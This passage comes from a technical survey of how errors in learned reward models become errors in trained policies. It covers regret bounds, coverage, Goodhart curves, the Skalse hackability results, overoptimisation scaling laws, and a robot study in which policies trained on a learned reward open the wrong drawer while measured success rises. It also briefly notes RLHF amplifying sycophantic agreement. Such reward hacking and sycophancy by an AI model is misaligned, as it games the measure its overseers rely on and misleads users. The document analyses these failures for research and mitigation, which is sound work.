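| Cost of fitting the reward | Low for a frozen classifier; methods that use the policy's own states as negatives refit it throughout training | High, because most methods train policies along the way; 1.3 to 4.4 million steps of practice in one simulated walking task | Low; less than 0.5% of the computation for policy training in InstructGPT |
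| Cost of policy training | One full run; from one to four hours on a real robot for simple tasks | Mostly included in fitting the reward, with another run if the reward is used elsewhere | One full run; about 320 GPU-days for a summarising model with 6.7 billion parameters |
| What the data leave undetermined | How successful states rank against one another, because nobody knows how often the user visited each; which route to take | Constants and potential-based shaping; how far ahead the demonstrator plans; the value of states that no demonstration reached | A constant for each prompt; the value of anything that both options share; how much better an answer is, as opposed to how reliably people prefer it |

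## How an error in the reward becomes an error in the policy

A learned reward never matches the true reward exactly. Some differences are harmless, such as the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. Others change which behaviour scores best, which is called reward misalignment. Regret is the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one. It depends more on whether the trained policy produces responses that the learned reward scores wrongly than on the average size of the errors.

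### Three parts of regret

Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return under the true reward and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return under the learned reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the policy that training produces. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{error on the best policy}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimiser's shortfall}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{error on the trained policy}}.$$

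*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this kind of split to prove guarantees for RLHF.

In the drawer example, suppose the best policy has a true return of 0.90 and a learned return of 0.85. The policy that grasps the handle and stays there has a true return of 0 and a learned return of 0.88. If training finds the second policy, the regret is 0.90. Underrating the best policy contributes 0.05, and overrating the trained one contributes 0.88. The optimiser's shortfall contributes −0.03, because the trained policy has the higher learned return. The shortfall is positive when training gets stuck or stops too early. More computation reduces only the shortfall, and it can increase the overrating. A weaker optimiser that missed the grasping policy might have found one that opens the drawer.

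Adding a constant to the learned reward lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount, so we can compare the two terms only after fixing the constant. A natural choice is the constant that makes the learned reward correct on average over its training data.

The third term is then usually the dangerous one. The best policy doesn't depend on the learned reward, so choosing it doesn't bias the error in either direction. Training selects the trained policy for its high score, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because the reward overrates it. Suppose 100 policies are equally good and the learned reward's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring policy is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 such policies, it is overrated by about 3.9, even though the reward is just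 as accurate. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize most.

### Coverage

Suppose a learned reward is exact on 99.9% of the data and too high by 10 on the other 0.1%. Its average error is only 0.01. But if a policy moves entirely into the region where the reward is wrong, the learned reward overrates it by 10, a thousand times the average error. Testing might miss this, because a random test set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none from that region.

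Coverage describes how well the data represent the situations that a policy reaches. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the data at each state and action, $d_\pi(s,a)$ the share of the policy's discounted visits there, and $\varepsilon$ the average absolute error of the reward on the data. Reweighting the data to match the policy's visits gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\big|\hat R - R\big| = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,\big|\hat R - R\big|\right] \le C_\pi\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

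In the example, the largest ratio $C_\pi$ is 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the bound gives exactly 10. It applies to one step, or to one complete answer from a language model. Over a long trajectory the errors add up, and applying the bound to both policies gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \text{optimiser's shortfall}.$$

If the policy reaches a region with no data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound can also be far too loose. If the error were 0.01 everywhere, no policy could encounter a larger error, but the bound would still allow an error of 10.

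Collecting more of the same kind of data lowers $\varepsilon$ but does not change the ratios. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) derives a similar regret bound, in which a coverage coefficient for the best policy multiplies an estimation error that falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. At that rate, offsetting a thousandfold increase in the coefficient would take a million times as many comparisons.

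*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) distinguishes global coverage, where the data covers every possible policy, from coverage of only the policies near the reference policy. RLHF may not need global coverage, because the KL penalty keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy.

### A reward that ranks 92% of pairs correctly

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. A language model produces one of three answers to a prompt. Answer 3 is rare and poor, but it has a superficial feature that raises its learned reward.

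| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Learned reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

This reward looks good on the model's own answers, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88. If we draw two different answers at random, the reward ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because nearly every such pair consists of answers 1 and 2.

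Training with a KL penalty multiplies each probability by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$ and rescales, the closed-form optimum that the discussion of comparisons derived. Gans gives the average true quality before training and in the limit of no penalty. The same formula supplies the values in between:

| Penalty | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean learned reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
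| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 77% | Almost 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| $\beta = 0.005$ | 31% | Almost 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Limit as $\beta$ approaches 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The mean learned reward rises steadily down the table. At first, most of the rise comes from moving probability from answer 2 to answer 1, which also improves the true quality. Once answer 2 has almost disappeared, the learned reward can rise only by moving probability from answer 1 to answer 3, which lowers the true quality. True quality peaks near $\beta = 0.035$, and below about $\beta = 0.008$ the trained policy is worse than the untrained one. A developer who tracked only the learned reward would not notice the decline.

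In the limit, the policy loses 0.50 compared with always giving answer 1. Adding 0.19 to every learned reward makes the reward right on average before training. With that adjustment, the loss splits into 0.09 from underrating answer 1, 0.43 from overrating answer 3, and −0.02 from the optimiser's shortfall. Gans also proves that if the learned reward equalled the true quality, training could not lower the average quality at any $\beta$, so the decline comes entirely from the reward's error.

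This rise and fall is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same pattern in a wide range of environments and explains it geometrically. Later experiments measure it in language models.

### Where the errors come from

A learned reward can be wrong because it was fitted to too few comparisons. Zhu and colleagues analyse a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, fitted to $n$ comparisons. The error in the weights scales as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This result covers only the features on which the compared answers differed. The number of features can be large. Liu and colleagues list 12,288 for the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

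More data doesn't help if the reward function can't represent the target. Suppose the drawer robot's camera can't see the floor, and each broken glass should deduct 5 points. If 2% of the pulls in the data break a glass, the best fit deducts 0.1 for every pull. A policy that learns to yank the drawer may break a glass half the time, so the correct average penalty would be 2.5 per pull, but the learned reward still deducts 0.1. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this compression in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, because a valid proof and a fabricated argument can end up with the same score. A single score also fixes one trade-off between aims such as helpfulness and safety, although users may want different trade-offs.

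If the model of the human is wrong, more data will not correct the errors it causes. For example, 70% of judges might prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one because they can't check the facts. The fitted reward would then rank the wrong answer higher, and a million more judgements from the same people would only measure the 70% more exactly. Disagreement between judges causes a related error. If half of them strongly prefer short answers and the other half strongly prefer long ones, the fitted reward does not depend on length, which suits neither group.

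Other errors come from features that only correlate with good answers. Liu and colleagues show a comparison from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements of chatbots. Asked about the president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was more accurate but also longer and more cautious. The comparison alone is consistent with rewarding any of these three qualities. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that features like length are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training amplifies them and breaks the correlation that made them useful. More data can correct the error if they include long wrong answers and short right ones.

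### Perfect feedback that is too expensive to use everywhere

The policy could inherit errors from the reward model even if a perfect judge supplied every label. Judging the more than 5 million answers from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, at two minutes each, would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work. A developer would instead fit a reward model to the judge's scores on a sample of answers. The reward model would still have to extrapolate to answers unlike those in the sample, and training would move the policy towards answers that the reward model overrated.

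Refitting the reward during training catches many of these errors, but it protects less well against an agent that plans. Such an agent may predict that a sequence of actions will score highly without having tried anything like it, so the error in the reward doesn't show up in the data until the agent has acted. For a chatbot in training, the result may be one bad answer, which can be labelled in the next batch. If a single attempt can cause serious damage, correcting the reward afterwards is too late to prevent it.

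### When a wrong reward is safe to optimise

The drawer and the three answers show that optimising a wrong reward can do harm, but not every wrong reward is harmful. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, can never lower the true reward. They call the two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

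$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi) > \hat J(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and any change of policy that raises one leaves the other the same or higher.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only decides which rooms to clean. Omitting the kitchen is safe here because it is worth no more than either room the proxy includes.

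The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has a value of 0.5 under both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes every randomised policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Their argument is simplest for policies that can remember an initial coin toss. If two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. The agent can reach any return in between by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between these two policies. Suppose some other policy has the same return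 as a 30% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but a 70% chance under the proxy. A 50% chance is then better than this policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy, which makes the pair hackable. The two percentages must therefore agree for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The result also holds for policies without memory and when the set is limited to policies that score close to the maximum. But if the set is finite and at least two of its policies behave differently, every true reward has a non-constant proxy that is unhackable even though it ranks the policies differently. A developer who doesn't know the true reward still can't check whether a particular proxy is unhackable.

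The theorems assume finite numbers of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step. They make no assumption about which policies training will visit, and they count a tiny reversal as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is arguably too strict and that hackable rewards often do no harm. They also note that behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward matters less because training is unlikely to find it, just as an agent learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change by accident. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized", and they recommend validating the trained policy before deployment.

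That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which don't determine how much true reward is lost in a reversal. If a learned reward is within 0.01 of the true reward for every answer, a policy that maximises it loses at most 0.02 in true reward, even though the pair is almost certainly hackable. In practice, nobody can establish such accuracy for every answer.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy under the true reward. Gans's example meets this definition, with a correlation of 0.88 and a fall in quality from 0.74 to 0.40.

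### The case for pessimism

Zhu and colleagues show that a policy can fail even when the data contain enough information to find a good one. Their example has four answers and two features that matter:

| | Feature A (true weight −1) | Feature B (true weight 0.1) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| Answer 2 | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| Answer 3 | No | No | 0 |
| Answer 4 | No | Yes | 0.1 |

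All but one of the $n$ judgements compare answers 1 and 2, which differ only in feature B. The remaining judgement compares answers 2 and 3 and provides all the evidence about feature A. Answer 3 is better, but under the Bradley–Terry model answer 2 still wins about 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted reward gives feature A a positive weight. The best policy under this reward chooses answer 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0 compared with answer 4. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more however large $n$ becomes, because the extra judgements all concern feature B.

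A pessimistic method keeps every set of weights that is statistically consistent with the comparisons. It rates each policy by the lowest return that any of these sets gives it, and picks the policy with the highest rating. Comparisons determine only differences in return, so returns here are measured relative to answer 3. Answers 1 and 2 stay poorly rated because the uncertainty about feature A never shrinks. The uncertainty about feature B shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the rating of answer 4 rises towards 0.1. With few judgements the method may pick answer 3, which loses only 0.1 in return.

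The three-part split explains why this works. As long as the true weights are among those the method keeps, which happens with high probability, the pessimistic rating of a policy is never above its true return. The method then can't overrate the trained policy, so the third term is at most zero. The optimiser's shortfall is also at most zero if the method finds the policy with the best rating. That leaves the first term, the amount by which the method underrates the best policy, which depends on how well the data cover that policy. Unlike the earlier bound, this guarantee doesn't require the data to cover the trained policy as well. However, pessimism may reject the best answer if it has features that the comparisons never tested.

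Zhu and colleagues prove that, when the data cover the best policy, no method can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor. They assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The constant in the guarantee grows exponentially with the largest reward the model allows, because it is hard to estimate how much better an answer is when it nearly always wins. For a reward that is not a weighted sum, they prove a weaker result with an error term that more data do not remove.

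Developers can't usually apply the method directly to a neural network, because finding the lowest return over all the networks that fit the data is too hard. Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations and interpret InstructGPT's KL penalty as one, since it keeps the policy close to answers that the data cover. The penalty is cruder than their method because it discourages every departure from the reference policy, even towards answers that the comparisons covered well.

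## Experiments on policies trained against learned rewards

In the three-answer example, true quality rose and then fell as the KL penalty weakened. Testing whether real language models follow this pattern requires measuring the true reward many times during training, and paying people for so many judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore uses a large reward model in place of people.

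### A large model as the judge

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they call the gold model, as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each smaller model and recorded the gold score throughout.

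They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-$n$ selection, the policy writes $n$ answers and the learned reward picks the highest-scoring one, so the policy itself needs no further training. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. For both, they measured the KL divergence from the initial policy. With best-of-$n$ it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, two simple formulas fit the gold scores:

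$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d).$$

The initial policy has a score of 0. The coefficients $a$ and $a'$ describe the early improvement, while $b$ and $b'$ describe how strongly over-optimisation lowers the score. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the score is $a^2/4b$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. It falls back to 0 at $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion answers, so best-of-$n$ rarely goes far past its peak. Reinforcement learning, whose curve peaks at $d = e^{a'/b' - 1}$, can go far past its peak because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

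Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the scores well when they extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They picked it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient, and its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

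The two coefficients may reflect two kinds of error. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with half the gold reward's variance. Selecting for a high learned reward then partly selects for noise, so the gold reward rises only two-thirds as much as the learned one. But it keeps rising, so such noise can't explain the fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data, which is the coverage problem.

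### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$ and $b'$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the number of parameters, so the researchers could predict the peak for a reward model of a given size.

More comparisons also raised the gold score, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing, and four passes gave 0.684. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which takes the same amount of training as those four passes, gave 0.655.

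In these experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the reward more quickly. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

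The popular KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. In this experiment, it therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed much more of it than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the learned score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

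### Limits of a synthetic judge

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter reward model, best-of-10 selection picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-1,000 picked an answer about a tornado, with a learned score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. Gao and colleagues include the riddle to show that individual questions don't follow the average trend. It also shows that the gold model can score an odd answer above a sensible one, even though the experiment treats its scores as correct.

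The curves from Gao and colleagues measure only the error between the learned reward and its labels. Ordinary RLHF also has an error between the labels and what people want, as when a judge prefers a confident but false answer. The researchers call the omission of this second error the main limitation of their work. The gold and learned reward models also share an architecture and may make similar mistakes, in which case the experiment would understate the problem. The policies were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and the researchers caution that the curves may not hold for systems that can.

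### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how their coefficients change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one and use it to calculate how far a policy should move from the reference policy when its reward is learned from $M$ comparisons.

In their model, every possible answer has an independent true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all answers relevant. The developer sees $M$ comparisons and may move the policy by a KL divergence of at most $K$. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain in true reward over the reference policy is at most

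$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean when $m$ is large. A policy with a divergence budget of $K$ can do about as well as choosing the best of $e^K$ answers, so it can score about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ above the mean. This matches the early rise in the curves of Gao and colleagues, where the gold score is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{K}$. The policy is also limited by the data, because a set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, and only about $2pM$ of these suit the prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other answer, so the policy can't do better than the best of those $2pM$.

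The researchers also construct a set of comparisons that comes close to this limit. It contains every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which is enough to rank them all. For large budgets, the guaranteed gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper bound. A similar guarantee holds if the label noise follows the Bradley–Terry model.

In practice, $K$ should grow in proportion to $\log(pM)$. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence, or choosing among about ten times as many answers. The returns on data diminish quickly. If $p = 0.01$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling only from $3.3\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$. Because nobody knows $p$ for a real system, the rule can guide how $K$ grows but can't set its starting value.

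The theory also doesn't explain the fall after the peak. Its proof uses the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the data, and maximising that estimate never lowers the average true reward. Under the theory, a policy with too large a budget stops improving but doesn't get worse. Any decline must come from a reward model that uses its data less well, as real ones do.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and found the $n$ at which best-of-$n$ selection had the highest average gold score. The table compares four formulas, each with two fitted constants, by how much of the variation in this peak they explain for the smallest reward model.

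| Peak gold score grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ here, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fits the smallest model slightly better. For the two larger reward models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fits better by a statistically significant margin. The fit is good even though the theory assumes that the gold scores for each prompt are normally distributed, and they were not.

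The researchers kept 300 comparisons per prompt and increased $M$ by adding prompts, from two in the smallest data set to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also did not train a policy. To check the best-of-$n$ results, they reweighted the sampled answers by the exponential of the learned reward, which approximates the ideal result of RLHF, and found the same pattern. They propose testing with human preferences and real policy training next.

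### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen. The work on reward variance showed that this can fail when an accurate reward separates the policy's typical answers too little to guide training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports another case, in which the more accurate kind of judge usually trained the worse policy.

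Their judges were language models that read two stories and wrote which was better. Some had ordinary supervised training and answered immediately. Others were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, and reasoned before answering. A 32-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and the reasoning judges agreed with it more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then trained policies using each judge's comparisons of newly written stories. But according to the gold model, the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings.

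Among judges with 4 billion parameters, further training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by the end of the comparison, when a policy trained with the original judge stood at 542. The best policy trained with the judge that answered immediately peaked at 961.

Raychev and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on stories written by people, but during policy training the judges compared stories written by a changing policy, so high measured accuracy doesn't guarantee high accuracy there. The experiment doesn't show whether reasoning itself was the problem, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model, like the judges that did better, was trained to answer immediately, so it may share their quirks. A limited follow-up with a different gold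 model was inconclusive overall.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A developer who kept measuring the gold score in these experiments would notice the decline. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure in robot training that such monitoring does not detect, because the measure of success goes up.

Their task is to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer opens by at least 54 millimetres. An unsuccessful attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if it opens the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator records both outcomes, but the reward model receives only camera images and the instruction. The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies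 of it with PPO against several frozen rewards, including Robometer and RoboReward, the general reward models described earlier. Each run used 5,040 attempts. The table gives the average changes on 512 test attempts, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success score | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, using its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
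| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion, read from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The first and last rows average five runs, and the other two average three. The 95% intervals extend about 3 to 5 points on either side, so chance could explain the rise of 1.6 points but not the three larger rises. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five runs with Robometer's success score. The starting policy, task and algorithm were the same, so the difference comes from the reward.

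Whether training on Robometer helped depends on how harmful it is to open the wrong drawer. If that is no worse than doing nothing, the training helped, though less than training on true completion did. If it does as much harm as opening the right drawer does good, the gain of 10.2 points and the loss of 10.9 roughly cancel out.

The researchers also tested the policies on a real robot arm, without further training, using a cabinet built to match the simulation. Each condition had 120 trials. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on true completion in 10.0%, and those trained on Robometer in 24.2%. The gap between the two rewards is 14.2 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion, but the difference between the two rewards could easily be due to chance.

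### Why the usual checks passed

A developer would normally check that the reward separates successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks. Luo and colleagues measured this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

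The overall figure is an average over different kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, in which the robot mostly achieved little. The AUROC was 0.539 against the first group and 0.914 against the second:

$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

The easy failures are so numerous that the overall figure hides the result for the harder ones. Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would have been about 0.76.

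Robometer's scores seem to depend on the action but not on which drawer the instruction means. When the researchers rescored the same videos with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.75 on average, and those that opened the top drawer scored 0.60. RoboReward made the same mistake. Liang and colleagues had included pairs of videos from different tasks in Robometer's training, but the type of action alone is often enough to judge such a pair. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

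### Predicting which failures grow

Success can rise alongside a particular failure because both compete with attempts that score much lower. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty makes this precise. If an outcome $c$ has probability $p_0(c)$ before training, its probability under the best policy is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]},$$

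where $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. When $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right].$$

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts, even if success scores higher still. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false statement. Agreement becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that for correcting the user.

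On the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its outcome, the formula with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise success from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Luo and colleagues used the individual scores and set $\beta$ so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. They predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only reweight behaviour the starting policy already shows, so it doesn't account for new behaviour that training creates.

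The researchers made this calculation after training, so a second task is a stronger test. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position rather than its colour, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores for stacking each cube. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from the second position, whichever cube it was. The researchers predicted that, with a decoy of nearly the same red, the robot would stack the wrong cube more often only if the decoy was in the second position.

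| Placement | Prediction before training | Wrong-object stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy in second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy in first | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target in first position, training with both near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the first placement, training on true success removed the wrong-object stacks, so the learned reward had again caused their increase. In the third, the blue decoy's low scores led the policy to use the target's position, which it did with both decoys.

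Luo and colleagues turn the rule into a check that a developer can run before training. The developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt by outcome, scores it with the learned reward, and flags the reward if a failure scores higher on average than the attempts it competes with. This takes 120 to 512 labelled attempts. The check was right in all nine of their full training studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance.

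It is hard to know which outcomes a failure should be compared with. In the second stacking placement, wrong-object stacks averaged 0.52, against 0.34 for all attempts. The comparison used for the drawers would have predicted more wrong-object stacks, but they disappeared. The developer also has to think of a failure before labelling it. So far the evidence comes from one team and two tasks, both involving a confusion between objects.

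### Putting the wrong drawer back

Wrong-object failures score well because the video shows something moving as the instruction describes. To remove this evidence, Luo and colleagues copy the simulator's state after each attempt, put every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and render the images again. Robometer then scores the new images, in which a robot that wrongly opened the upper drawer appears to have opened nothing.

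On the drawer task, the average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61. The check therefore predicted no increase in these failures. After training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with true completion. In the stacking placement where Robometer had failed, wrong-object stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer.

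Rendering the images a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the benefit comes from the reset. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, but 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer that far. Training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it doesn't work as it stands for training on a real robot. It also hides side effects. If the robot knocked a glass off the cabinet while opening the right drawer, the new images would show the glass back in its place, and the reward would not count the damage.

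### Testing for two kinds of failure

When the true reward peaks and then falls, a developer can find the problem just by measuring it regularly during training, and can then use the version of the policy saved at the peak. A developer can also get an early warning from best-of-$n$ selection by asking people to judge the answers with the highest learned reward at $n = 10$, 100 and 1,000. Gao and colleagues found a similar relationship between learned and gold scores in best-of-$n$ selection and reinforcement learning, so a fall at large $n$ would be a reason to expect one in reinforcement learning. An accuracy test on ordinary answers can't replace these checks because of the coverage problem.

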